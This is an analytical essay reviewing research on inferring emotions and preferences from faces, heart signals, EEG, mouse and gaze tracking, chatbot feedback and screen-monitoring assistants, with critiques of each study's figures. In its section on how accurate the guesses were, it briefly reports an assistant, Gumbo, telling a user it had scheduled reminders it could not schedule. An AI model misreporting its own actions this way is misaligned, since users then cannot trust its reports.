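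The experts coded the faces by hand because they found that the available software systematically misread certain movements. Such software could therefore get the movements wrong before inferring any emotion from them. However, actors posing for a book may avoid obvious expressions, and a still photograph doesn't show the timing of a smile or a frown.

Researchers who see more order in facial expressions do not claim that each emotion has one fixed face. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues find regularities across cultures. In a commentary replying to Barrett and colleagues, they argue that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful even if they don't match six emotions one-to-one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. They propose studying the face together with the voice, head and rest of the body,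 which could help identify an embarrassed smile, for instance.

This reply is reasonable, but a pattern that holds across cultures can still be a poor guide to what an individual feels. People everywhere may smile more at weddings than at funerals, yet a particular guest at a wedding could be smiling out of politeness. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, describe the debate as unresolved, but they also call for research on how people express emotions with the whole body and in context. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how much information faces add once an observer knows the situation. Neither position justifies inferring an emotion from a single image of a face.

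*From seeing to showing* notes that research has also focused more on how people perceive expressions than on how they produce them. This is a problem for software whose training labels come from people looking at photographs, because it learns which emotion a face suggests to an observer, and the person in the photograph may have felt something else.

Even a perfect reader of faces would miss some feelings that matter for preferences. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists regret, jealousy and envy among the emotions that appear to have no distinctive facial expression. A camera might therefore record a viewer's laughter at a video but not their regret about spending an hour watching videos. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response* reviewed 55 studies of reactions to consumer products and found a more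 basic problem, which is that researchers inferred emotions inconsistently from the same facial movements.

### Pulse recordings from daily life

*Take it Personally* (Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski, August 2026) tested whether a smartwatch can detect strong emotions in daily life. For four weeks, 48 people wore a watch that measured their pulse with light, and an app occasionally asked them whether they had felt an intense emotion some minutes earlier. Their answers were the ground truth, and the model only had to detect that an emotion was intense, not which emotion it was.

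The researchers first trained a model on recordings from 22 people, without emotion labels. It learned general patterns in the pulse, partly by predicting later stretches of a recording from earlier ones. They used two more people to check the training and held out the remaining 24. Those 24 supplied 3,066 labelled moments, of which 1,475 were intense.

To compare results, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

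F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They calculated it separately for each possible answer and averaged the results. By this measure, the invented news app would score about 0.67, and tossing a coin for each article would score about 0.48. The table shows the pretrained model's scores, after further training on each task, for people who were not in its training data.

| Task | Random guessing | Pretrained model |
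|---|---|---|
| Seated or on a treadmill, in the laboratory | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Seven different activities, in the laboratory | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Still or moving, in daily life | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Intense emotion or not, in daily life | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The model could use pulse recordings to distinguish activities, even in people whose recordings were not used in its training, but for intense emotions it did no better than guessing.

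Training on data from the same person helped. In a further test, the researchers trained a separate model for each person on the first 30% of that person's days and tested it on the last 50%. These personal models scored 0.54, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. Models trained only on other people's data scored at most 0.44, and adding the person's own data raised this to at most 0.47. The personal models did equally well without pretraining.

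The improvement from 0.49 to 0.54 is statistically significant but too small to be of much practical use. It also depends on asking people about their feelings. The 24 participants, who could earn up to $150, labelled an average of 128 moments each. Someone who wanted a watch to infer their feelings would first have to answer many such questions too.

The pulse may contain somewhat more information than these scores suggest. An earlier model picked many of the moments people were asked about, based on bodily signs of intense emotion. The moments it picked that people then described as not intense were false alarms, and they were probably harder to classify than ordinary moments. Kunc and colleagues also mention that this method had collected over 37% more reports of emotion than asking at random times, so the earlier model could detect emotion to some extent. They used only ten-second stretches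 of pulse data, without data from the watch's motion sensor, which might have helped to separate emotion from movement.

The test conditions were otherwise favourable. The participants were healthy and shared a nationality and language. The researchers excluded people with a body mass index of 30 or more because their signal was poorer, and they warn that optical sensors can also work less well on darker skin.

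### Why other studies report higher scores

Some studies that infer emotions from heart signals report accuracy above 90%. *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (Irfan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2025) used electrical recordings of the heart from experiments that induced emotions with films, pictures and other tasks. Its model distinguished positive from negative emotions with 95.6% accuracy for people whose data it had trained on, and 69.9% for new people.

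The higher figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers cut each recording, which had a single emotion label, into ten-second stretches, then trained the model on three quarters of these and tested it on the rest. The model could therefore succeed by recognising the recording, perhaps from the shape of that person's heartbeat, without detecting any emotion. Kunc and colleagues avoided this by never splitting a day's data between training and testing, and their personal models improved far less.

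In a much broader comparison, *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, April 2026) tested 16 types of model on 19 public datasets of pulse and skin response, and examined whether models trained on one kind of data worked on another. Models trained on real-life data reached an F1 score of 0.79 on laboratory data, which the researchers describe as good generalisation.

That figure is the best score from many combinations of model and signal, so it is partly a matter of luck. If 16 models all had a true score of 0.50 and chance typically moved each result by 0.05, the highest would be about 0.59 on average. The effect is smaller when the models make similar mistakes. When Singh and colleagues trained models on all the real-life datasets except one and tested them on that one, the best score was only 0.49. They used just two types of model for this test, so there were fewer chances of a lucky result.

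The datasets also differ in how they label emotions. Ten of the 19 use participants' own reports, but eight use labels based on what participants were watching or doing. Those labels would count someone watching a frightening film as frightened even if they found it silly. In one of the eight datasets, people lifted a chair, jumped, walked and ran. A model can do well on such data by detecting exertion, which is clear from the pulse, as the activity tests in *Take it Personally* confirm. When Singh and colleagues tested models trained on stimulus or activity labels against what people said they felt, the best score was 0.63. Models trained on experts' labels did better, but those labels came from a single dataset of 38 people in online job interviews.

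A few real-life results in *FEEL* are much better. On recordings from 88 people who reported their emotional experiences over five days, the best model scored 0.81 for arousal and 0.94 for whether the emotion was pleasant. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer was. If an F1 score covers only the "pleasant" answers, a model that always guesses "pleasant" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of pleasant moments, b, so it scores 2b / (1 + b). If 90% of moments were pleasant, that would be 0.95. Singh and colleagues list the best model for each dataset but not the score for always guessing the same answer.

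### Predicting what shoppers prefer from brain activity

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record electrical activity in the brain. Byrne and colleagues reviewed 174 papers that used it or a related method in marketing research, and singled out two measures as the most consistent signs of preference. One is frontal alpha asymmetry, which compares the power of alpha waves (a slow rhythm of about 8 to 12 cycles a second) at the front of the head:

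asymmetry = log(power on the right) − log(power on the left)

Researchers usually take weaker alpha waves to mean a more active region. A higher score then implies more activity on the left, which they associate with wanting to approach something. The other measure is the late positive potential, a change in voltage that begins about 400 milliseconds after someone sees a product. It grows with the strength of the reaction, but it may not show whether the person loves or hates the product, a limitation the pulse also has.

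Even these measures gave mixed results across the papers. Some papers found that another brain response, which occurs after about 200 milliseconds, was weaker for products that people preferred, while others found it was stronger. Byrne and colleagues link such inconsistencies to psychology's wider problem of results that other researchers can't reproduce, and suggest small effects and selective reporting as possible causes.

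Byrne and colleagues place more hope in machine learning. Traditional regression methods classified preferences correctly about 60% of the time, while the best neural networks reached 94%. But they warn that an EEG recording yields so many measurements that a flexible model can easily find patterns that hold only for the recordings it trained on. The 94% figure means little unless the researchers tested the model on new recordings, and for a product meant to work on new users, they would have to test it on new people.

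Most of the machine-learning studies in the review tried to predict either what people said they preferred or what they bought. When the aim is to predict stated preferences, EEG can at best reproduce the answer to a question, at much greater expense. EEG could add to a questionnaire if it helped predict later purchases that people's answers had failed to predict. To show this, researchers would need to compare predictions from the answers alone with predictions from the answers and EEG together, using people whose data had not been used to train the model.

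The product recommendation experiment by Koutroumpas and colleagues allows a rough comparison between EEG and asking people. Their classifiers, trained on each person's own recordings, told two categories of product apart about 55% of the time at best. Participants who were asked to choose among all four categories (exact match, substitute, complement or irrelevant) agreed with the dataset's labels 71% of the time.

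The researchers also tested classifiers on people left out of the training data, using the 19 participants whose recordings were good enough. Average accuracy was 53% overall and ranged from 42% to 64% across the six pairs of categories. It was highest for distinguishing complements from substitutes, one of the hardest pairs for the personal classifiers. With so few people, some of the variation between pairs is probably due to chance.

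Asking people how likely they were to buy each product separated the categories more clearly. On a five-point scale, the median was 4 for exact matches and 1 for irrelevant products. The frontal asymmetry score also varied between categories and was highest for exact matches, but Koutroumpas and colleagues interpret it inconsistently. They link higher scores with withdrawal when describing their method, but treat the highest score as a sign of approach when discussing their results. If the first interpretation were right, participants would have been most averse to the products that best matched the search.

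Byrne and colleagues recommend combining EEG with eye tracking and facial expression analysis. Eye tracking can at least show which product someone was looking at. The case for adding facial analysis is weaker, because they say it can detect specific emotions such as anger and disgust, an assumption that Barrett and colleagues dispute.

### What companies have filed and what they have sold

Companies have nevertheless proposed devices that would track emotions all day. Meta filed a US patent application for one in December 2025, and the patent office published it on 2 July 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), smart glasses, a phone, a watch or a smart speaker would record the user's speech, and a model would infer emotions from words, tone, pace, sighs and laughter. The system would log each reading with the time, place and what the user was doing. It could also use pupil size, blinking,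 screen time and the posts the user views or likes.

The system would then summarise the results for the user. In one example, it reports that the user sighs most often before bed and is happiest with friends. It can also show the words it based an inference on, such as harsh words it took as a sign of anger. This would let users spot some mistakes, for example when they were only quoting a line from a film. Showing the evidence would help less with a sigh, which could mean sadness, relief or tiredness.

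Meta's published document is a patent application, although The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026) reports that the patent has been granted. The US patent office normally publishes applications about 18 months after the first filing, whether or not it later approves them. Approval would not show that the system works, because inventors don't have to provide accuracy figures from tests on users. Meta has not announced such a product, and a spokesperson said that the company often files patents for ideas it may never use.

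Other large companies have made similar patent filings. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) mentions a Microsoft filing for recording body language and expressions in meetings, and filings from Amazon and Nvidia for inferring emotions from sound. EU law has largely banned using such systems to infer emotions at work since February 2025.

Amazon did sell a device of this kind, the Halo fitness band, launched in 2020. Its Tone feature analysed the pitch and pace of the wearer's voice and reported how they came across, for example as calm or frustrated. Judging how someone comes across is more modest than judging what they feel, and wearers could check the result by asking the people they had been talking to. Amazon processed the voice samples on the phone and then deleted them, but the band still drew criticism over privacy. Amazon left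 the microphone out of the next model in 2021 and discontinued the line in 2023, without giving privacy as the reason.

Meta's application also describes a fitness coach that would act on the emotions it inferred. It would make the workout easier if the user seemed tired or discouraged, and might "admonish" them if they seemed to have energy to spare. The coach could be right that someone is tired and still be wrong to make the workout easier, because a runner preparing for a race may want to keep going despite being tired. It could find out by asking the user before the workout.

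## Mouse and eye movements as training data for chatbots

Mouse movements are much easier to collect than pulse or brain recordings, and a company could train a chatbot on them instead of asking people which answers they like.

Companies usually begin this kind of training by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They then train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score, so that the preferred answer tends to score higher. If two answers have scores a and b, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is:

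P(first preferred) = 1 / [1 + e^(b − a)]

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores. A shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scores and adjusts the chatbot to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable and the other less probable. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, point out that this training normally uses only the final choice and ignores how the person read the answers before choosing.

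### Predicting which answer people preferred

Chang and colleagues tested whether mouse and gaze data could fill that gap. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and had them question chatbots about Wikipedia topics the workers had probably heard of but did not know well. In some tasks the workers saw one answer at a time, and in others they saw answers from two chatbots side by side and marked the one they preferred before asking their next question.

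Software first learned to estimate from each worker's webcam where on the screen they were looking. The page then recorded the positions of the worker's gaze and pointer about ten times a second, including which part of the text each was on. The dataset covers 1,336 tasks by 59 workers, and the main tests used 695 side-by-side comparisons.

The researchers used these records to calculate how far the worker had read in each answer and how long they had spent on it. Workers tended to read more of the answer they preferred and to spend longer on it. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, predicted the worker's choice from these measurements and the lengths of the texts. The researchers later trained chatbots on the predictions, and the last column shows the results.

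| Source of the preferences | Accuracy | Improvement in chatbot's score |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 55% | +0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | +0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | +0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | +0.19 |
| Workers' own stated preferences | – | +0.11 |

The text alone was of little help in predicting which answer the worker preferred. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger language model, picked the preferred answer only 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The answers came from good chatbots and rarely contained obvious mistakes.

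Behaviour was far less informative about a single answer, which is what chatbots usually show. When workers rated one answer from 1 to 5, mouse and gaze data explained only about 5% of the variation in their ratings, partly because workers rarely changed their rating within a session.

### Why the mouse seemed to beat the workers' own answers

Chang and colleagues then trained eight small chatbots, of 1 to 4 billion parameters, on the predicted preferences. For comparison, they also trained each chatbot on the preferences the workers had stated. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each chatbot's answers to 300 questions from 1 to 10, before and after training. Training on the mouse-based predictions raised the average score by 0.35 points, compared with 0.11 for training on the stated preferences.

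The researchers' explanation is that the stated preferences didn't show how confident the workers were. A worker's choice records which answer they preferred but not how strongly, whereas a reward model gives its favourite a probability p. For example, training could weight each pair of answers by 2p − 1, so that a pair with a 90% favourite counts for 0.8 and a pair with a 55% favourite for only 0.1. Without such weights, a choice that a worker made almost at random counts as much as one they were sure about. For all the reward models, Chang and colleagues used a version of DPO that emphasises confident predictions, but they used a different version for the stated preferences. They could have made the comparison fairer by asking the workers how sure they were.

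The mouse-based model also depended on the workers' stated choices, because it learned from them which movements go with a preference. A model trained on hundreds of choices can correct for careless ones. For example, if a worker reads one chatbot response to the end, ignores the other and then clicks the wrong button, the model may still predict the choice the worker meant to make. That would be a good reason to add behavioural data to people's answers, but not to replace their answers with it.

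The final scores also did not measure what the workers wanted. GPT-4.1 mini rated the answers for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, without any information about the workers. The mouse-based model's predictions contradicted the workers in about 37% of comparisons. A chatbot trained on those predictions may give better answers by a general standard, but that doesn't show that the workers were wrong about what they preferred.

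The size of the advantage from mouse data is uncertain too. Training on mouse movements did better than training on stated preferences for seven of the eight chatbots, but OLMo 2 1B alone accounts for about 45% of the total difference. Without it, the average advantage falls from 0.24 points to 0.15. GPT-4.1 mini also gave OLMo's answers from before this training average scores ranging from 4.23 to 4.62, depending on which trained version it was comparing them with.

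Chang and colleagues checked the AI judge against human raters, but only for one chatbot and 30 questions, with two people rating each answer. The raters thought that training on mouse and gaze together had improved the chatbot overall, and that training on text alone had not. But GPT-4.1 mini's overall scores rose by the same 0.47 points for both. The raters' overall ratings also correlated only weakly with each other, at about 0.25 to 0.35. They saw no answers from the chatbots trained on mouse movements alone or on stated preferences, so the most surprising result depends entirely on the AI judge.

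### How much the mouse adds

The 64% accuracy is probably too high. The researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. When they kept every feature, accuracy was 61%. They also don't report keeping each worker's comparisons together when they split the data for training and testing. Since 27 people did 80% of the tasks, the model had probably been trained on data from most of the workers it was tested on. Adding the identities of the five most active workers did not improve the predictions, which is somewhat reassuring, but only a test on new people could show whether the model predicts as well for them.

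The ranking of the signals is also uncertain. Across 695 comparisons, mouse and gaze data together gave about ten more correct predictions than mouse data alone, which gave about twelve more than gaze data alone.

Mouse movements were useful partly because long answers did not fit in their boxes, so workers had to move the pointer into a box to scroll through the rest. Pointer and eye movements matched closely on medium and long answers but only weakly on short ones, where the random forest relied more on gaze. On an ordinary chatbot page, people can often scroll without pointing at the line they are reading, and on a phone there is no pointer. Scroll distance might provide some of the same information, but it is as ambiguous as dwell time.

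The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and rate what they read. Ordinary users don't have to do either, and may skim a good answer for one fact and leave.

### Looking at something and choosing it

Better equipment gives similar results. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory eye tracker recorded 30 people as they each made 60 choices between two AI-generated pictures. A model trained on gaze data predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data with 68% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. On average, participants looked at the picture they chose for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13 seconds.

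The last picture they looked at predicted the choice better than all those features together, with 76% accuracy. But people's eyes moved towards the chosen picture only about a second before they pressed a key, so a company would gain little by predicting the choice instead of waiting for it. Papadopoulos and colleagues think it may be premature to train reward models on gaze without asking people what they prefer.

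They see more promise in using gaze to estimate confidence. People looked back and forth between the pictures more often when they were unsure, 0.38 times a second compared with 0.31 when they were confident. The number of switches distinguished confident choices from less confident ones with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing "less confident". A company could weight people's choices by this estimate of confidence, which would supply the information missing from the stated preferences in Chang and colleagues' experiment. However, the estimates were checked against the participants' own reports of their confidence, which they had given by pressing one more key.

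A result from film menus looks much stronger. In *Through Their Eyes*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) analysed 575 sessions in which someone clicked on one of 15 films. In more than 90% of them, the clicked film was one of the two that the person's eyes and pointer had spent the most time on. Two films picked at random would include the clicked one 13% of the time. But the pointer must reach a film before anyone can click on it, and people usually look at what they are clicking, so the signal partly records the choice itself.

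Attention and preference can also differ. In *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements*, Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025) tracked 47 people as they chose products from pages of search results. The pointer was on average 373 pixels from where the person was looking, on a screen 1,280 pixels wide. Mouse movements could still predict fairly well whether an advertisement had attracted much of someone's gaze. But about 82% of clicks were not on advertisements, so people often looked at advertisements they did not choose.

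Some reward models use predicted rather than recorded eye movements. Lee and colleagues used reading times that another model predicted from the text. They spread each word's predicted time over the neighbouring words, since readers also take in some of the text around the word they are looking at. On one dataset, this raised accuracy from about 68% to 75%. The predicted times may help a reward model judge which words matter, but they depend only on the text, so the improvement can't come from anything a particular person did.

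### Copying, follow-up messages and edits

Chatbot users also leave evidence of what they think of an answer when they copy it, edit it or complain about it in their next message. These acts are deliberate, unlike most pointer movements, but people usually do them to get their work done, not to train a chatbot.

Copying suggests that someone liked an answer, but not copying is much weaker evidence that they disliked it. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that people copy an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to copy that type of answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people like 70% of answers. For factual questions, they copy half of the answers they like, but in casual conversation they copy only 5% of them. The chance that someone liked an answer they did not copy is then 0.35 / 0.65, or 54%,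 for a factual question. In casual conversation it is 0.665 / 0.965, or 69%, almost the same as the original 70%.

The researchers' method estimates both whether users like an answer and how inclined they are to copy it, so it doesn't treat every uncopied answer as a failure. They tested it on copying simulated from existing ratings, and in the simulation nobody copied an answer they disliked. Real users may copy faulty code to test it, or send a bad answer to a friend as a joke.

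Follow-up messages are more common than ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed conversations between 372 developers at Google and a coding assistant. The developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns, while a language model detected a positive or negative tone in about 8%, mostly negative. The model's labels matched the researchers' reading of the messages in 75% of cases. Tone was only weakly related to whether developers kept using the assistant (correlation 0.15), and Nam and colleagues note that a correct answer can frustrate people who don't understand it.

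Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied public collections of chatbot conversations in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. A language model asked to label every message identified only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise was rare, and some users praised a chatbot for fulfilling harmful requests, so a company that simply rewarded praised answers would encourage its chatbot to fulfil such requests.

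Liu and colleagues also had a stronger chatbot rewrite answers in response to users' complaints, and trained two smaller chatbots on the rewritten answers. They compared this with training on new answers that the stronger chatbot wrote without seeing the complaints. Training on the rewritten answers led to higher scores on short test questions in three of four comparisons, but lower scores on longer and harder questions in all four.

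*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) replies that complaints are useful but AI judges often miss the improvement. The researchers had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller one fixed it in 53% with the complaint and 26% without it. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

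This is a further reason to doubt the scores in Chang and colleagues' experiment, since an AI judge may miss what mattered to a user. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used an AI judge to decide whether a revision had fixed the problem. On real conversations, that judge's agreement with a human was only 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also set aside about half of the complaints as irrelevant to other users, such as a remark that a requested pasta recipe should be vegan. Such a remark is useless for training a chatbot for everyone, though it could help an assistant that serves one person.

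An edit shows what someone wanted instead of the chatbot's words, but even edits can be misleading training data. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 medical notes drafted by an AI system and corrected by clinicians. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the system's inputs did not support. For example, a doctor might add a recent test result that the system had never received. The doctor is right to add it, but a model trained on the corrected note may learn to invent test results.

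Clinicians' real edits are not public, so the researchers tested this with simulated edits to hospital summaries, based on what clinicians had written. Training on all the edits made the summaries cover more of what clinicians considered important, but one model's average rating for factual accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. The researchers then used a language model to remove edits that the patient's earlier records did not support. Training on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement in coverage, with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they judged the original model's summary more faithful to the records than the one from the model trained on all the edits. In nine, they judged the summary from the model trained on the filtered edits at least as faithful as the original model's.

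## Assistants that infer what a user wants from screen activity and memory

An assistant that serves one person can remember that they asked for a vegan recipe. Some assistants also try to infer what the person wants by watching what they do on a computer. A mouse movement provides information about one item on one page, but a record of the whole screen might show that someone is moving house, worried about money and behind on a deadline.

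### From screenshots to written guesses

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a record of a person's computer use into a list of plain sentences about that person. The list is called a general user model, or GUM.

The program takes screenshots as the user types and clicks. A model that can read images transcribes the screen and describes what the user did. A language model then reasons about what this suggests, writes a guess, and rates the evidence for it from 1 to 10. The program converts this rating to a confidence between 0 and 1. The language model is instructed to be cautious, because the user may only have glanced at something on the screen. It also estimates how quickly each guess will go out of date, since a guess that someone is a doctoral student will usually stay true for longer than a guess that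 they are fixing a particular bug.

When the system makes a new guess, it searches for older guesses on the same subject. If it finds a related one, the language model rewrites that guess using all the evidence and may raise or lower its confidence score. In one example, the paper's first author kept switching between a draft and a video, and the system guessed that the author looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a score of 6. After the author sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the guess became "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a score of 10. The new guess is broader and has a higher score, although two episodes are weak evidence that the distraction is regular.

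### From a wedding invitation to a rented suit

Shaikh and colleagues also built Gumbo, an assistant that uses these guesses to offer help. When a friend's wedding invitation appeared on the first author's screen, the system assigned a confidence of 1.0 to the invitation but only 0.4 to the guess that the author needed to buy or rent a suit, which was not stated on the screen.

Gumbo then collected related guesses that the author was going to the wedding in Chicago (0.8), owned no suitable clothes (0.6) and needed to save money (0.5). It based the second guess on visits to clothing sites and the third on checks of a bank account. If the three guesses were independent, the chance that all of them were right would be 24%, though a cheap suit might still appeal to someone who didn't need to save money.

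From these guesses the language model wrote several suggestions, including a search for cheap suit rentals in Chicago. To decide whether to show a suggestion, it estimates the probability p that the user would value it. It also rates three things from 1 to 10: the benefit of helping (B), the cost of an unwanted interruption (F), and the cost of staying silent when the user needs help (S). Gumbo speaks up if the expected result of doing so is better than that of silence:

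pB − (1 − p)F > −pS, which means p > F / (B + F + S)

If the user is rushing to meet a deadline, the ratings might be 3 for benefit, 9 for interruption and 2 for silence, and Gumbo would need to be 64% sure that a suggestion is useful before showing it. If all three ratings are equal, it needs to be only 33% sure, so it can show suggestions that are almost twice as likely to be useless as useful. Too many suggestions got through, so the researchers added a limit of one a minute. They blame the rule for judging each suggestion separately, when a tenth interruption is more annoying than a first. Another weakness is that all the numbers come from the same language model. If it wrongly infers that someone needs a suit, it will probably overrate the benefit of finding one.

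Gumbo carries out a suggestion itself if it can do so without irreversible effects. It therefore searched for rental shops within the author's budget and left the ordering to the author.

### What the privacy filter lets through

Before the system makes any guesses, a filter checks whether it should use the observation. The filter applies Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow only in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. A language model looks up what the system has already recorded about the user's sharing habits. It then answers five questions, including what kind of information this is, whom it concerns and who would receive it. A banking password should be blocked because the user has never shared one. But Gumbo's guess about the author's budget came from bank account checks, so the filter evidently doesn't block everything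 about money.

In a study with 18 people's emails, participants flagged 7 of 180 guesses as violations of their privacy. One person was surprised that the system named some of their friends. Another flagged three violations and complained that the system had mistaken the contents of a phishing email for their own interests. This also shows that outsiders can alter a profile by sending messages. In a later study, the filter let through sensitive topics because a participant had discussed them with other people. People tell friends many things that they wouldn't want a program to store, so their past sharing is a poor guide to what the program may keep.

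### How accurate the guesses were

In the email study, the system read each person's last 200 emails, and the participants judged 76% of its guesses to be true. Versions without the search for older guesses, or without any revision, did almost as well (73% and 74%). The full system's advantage was supposed to be calibration, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a true guess and 0 for a false one:

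Brier = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better. The table compares the system's scores with what it would have scored by giving every guess the same confidence.

| | Emails (18 people) | Screen activity (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses judged true | 76% | 79% |
| Brier score of the system | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Brier score if every confidence were 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score if every confidence equalled the share judged true | 0.18 | 0.17 |

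With emails, the system's scores were barely better than giving every guess the same score, and with screen activity they were worse than giving every guess 50%, though the researchers describe the system as well calibrated in both studies. Most of the error came from true guesses that received low scores. This is safer than overconfidence, and in the email study every guess with the top score was true. But Gumbo's calculations need actual probabilities, and these scores are not reliable enough to be used that way.

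The screen study was also very small, with five participants who were all acquaintances of the researchers or of their acquaintances. One said they would never have installed the program otherwise. After a silent first day, Gumbo made suggestions for four days, and participants rated a quarter of them 6 or 7 out of 7. One person received a moving plan that took account of a roommate, a budget and a moving date. Another found new video streamers to watch through a suggestion based on dwell time, specifically where they had paused and replayed a stream. But about 21% of the suggestions were promising and then failed in execution. For example, one participant received a message saying that Gumbo had scheduled reminders, although it could not schedule them. Other suggestions were for things people had already done or were already doing.

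### Guessing why people do things

A correct guess about a user may reveal little about what they want. A student who has a chatbot do her homework might simply want it done, or might want to learn the subject but lack the time. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer such motives by repeatedly grouping observations from several days and asking a language model what connects them.

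Nine people rated the new statements and a GUM's guesses on a scale from −3 to 3. They agreed more that the new statements revealed something important about them (1.17 compared with −0.37) but rated these statements somewhat less accurate (1.30 compared with 1.72). The drop in accuracy was not statistically significant, though a study of nine people could easily miss a real drop. Knowing how people rate statements written about somebody else would also help, because a general description of a busy, conflicted person fits many of us.

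In a second study with 12 people, an agent that used these statements proposed actions that addressed people's underlying needs better than an ordinary agent's did (4.60 compared with 3.84 out of 7). The two agents' proposals were equally useful for the task at hand. However, the system also made a new kind of error. It inferred that one man's cooking with friends competed with his research, and presented this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed but not that he should cook less. The system could not infer which part of his time he regretted from screen activity that showed only how he divided it.

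### Learning when to interrupt

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant built partly on GUM that learns from each user when to offer help. Ten people used it for a week. The researchers counted a thumbs-up as a correct suggestion, a thumbs-down or dismissal as a false alarm, and a request for help while Coco was silent as a miss. The F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. If precision and recall were equal, about half of the suggestions would have been welcome by the end. The study had no comparison group, and the score would also have risen if people had stopped asking for help, because fewer misses would have been recorded.

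In a test that suggests who benefits, another language model simulated four users and decided when each would want help. The table gives F1 scores for one version of Coco when it started with no knowledge of the user, when it received a written description of the user, and when it learned from examples of when the user wanted help.

| Simulated user | No knowledge | Written description | Learned from examples |
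|---|---|---|---|
| Wants as much automated as possible | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Eager and hands-on | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Wants to learn | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Reserved | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Nearly all the improvement from learning came from the first two characters. A description of what the user wanted worked better for the reserved one. The average false-alarm rate also rose from about 5% to 25%, so an assistant trained this way could suit people who like being helped but irritate others.

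### Preferences that nobody mentions

Assistants that keep a long record of conversations could also pick up things that a user never mentions. *CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 invented users whose histories contain text, images and voice messages. The histories include explicit clues, which the user says or puts at the centre of a photo, and implicit clues in the background, such as pet supplies at the edge of several selfies or a cat that meows during voice messages. The systems answered questions with four options about the user's belongings, habits and likely choices.

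| Average score | Explicit clues | Implicit clues |
|---|---|---|
| Best system using written captions of images and sound | 74.8% | 41.9% |
| Best system using the original images and sound | 79.3% | 51.4% |
| People reading the captions | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| People using the original images and sound | 80.2% | 54.2% |

Guessing would score 25%. People who went through the original material did only slightly better on implicit clues than the best system, presumably because they too overlooked objects in the background. But people who read captions found almost as many implicit clues as explicit ones, while the systems that used captions did not. So the captions seem to have kept much of the evidence, and the systems failed to find it or put it together.

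More detailed image captions raised the average score on implicit clues from 26.9% to 46.4%, but the score for saying when the history did not contain an answer fell by 16.9 percentage points. More detail about background objects gives a system more material for unfounded guesses. Hu and colleagues used mid-sized models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The invented users were also designed so that each clue meant something, whereas the cat bed in a real photo might belong to a neighbour.

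### Ranking a dislike above a long look

An assistant needs a rule for choosing between a passive signal and a statement when they conflict. On X, enough predicted likes and replies can outweigh a predicted "not interested". Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam (2026) describe a health dashboard that a language model redesigns for each user. The model must remove any panel on which the user presses "dislike", whatever the user's health goals, and should consider enlarging a panel if the user rests the pointer on it for a long time. The model should treat moving a panel to the top as a sign of priority.

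The ranking is sensible because a dislike is a deliberate answer to a clear question, while a resting pointer is as ambiguous as any other dwell time. But the only thing enforcing a dislike is the phrase "Must Remove" in the model's instructions. The system does not check the finished layout for disliked panels, although a few lines of ordinary code could delete them.

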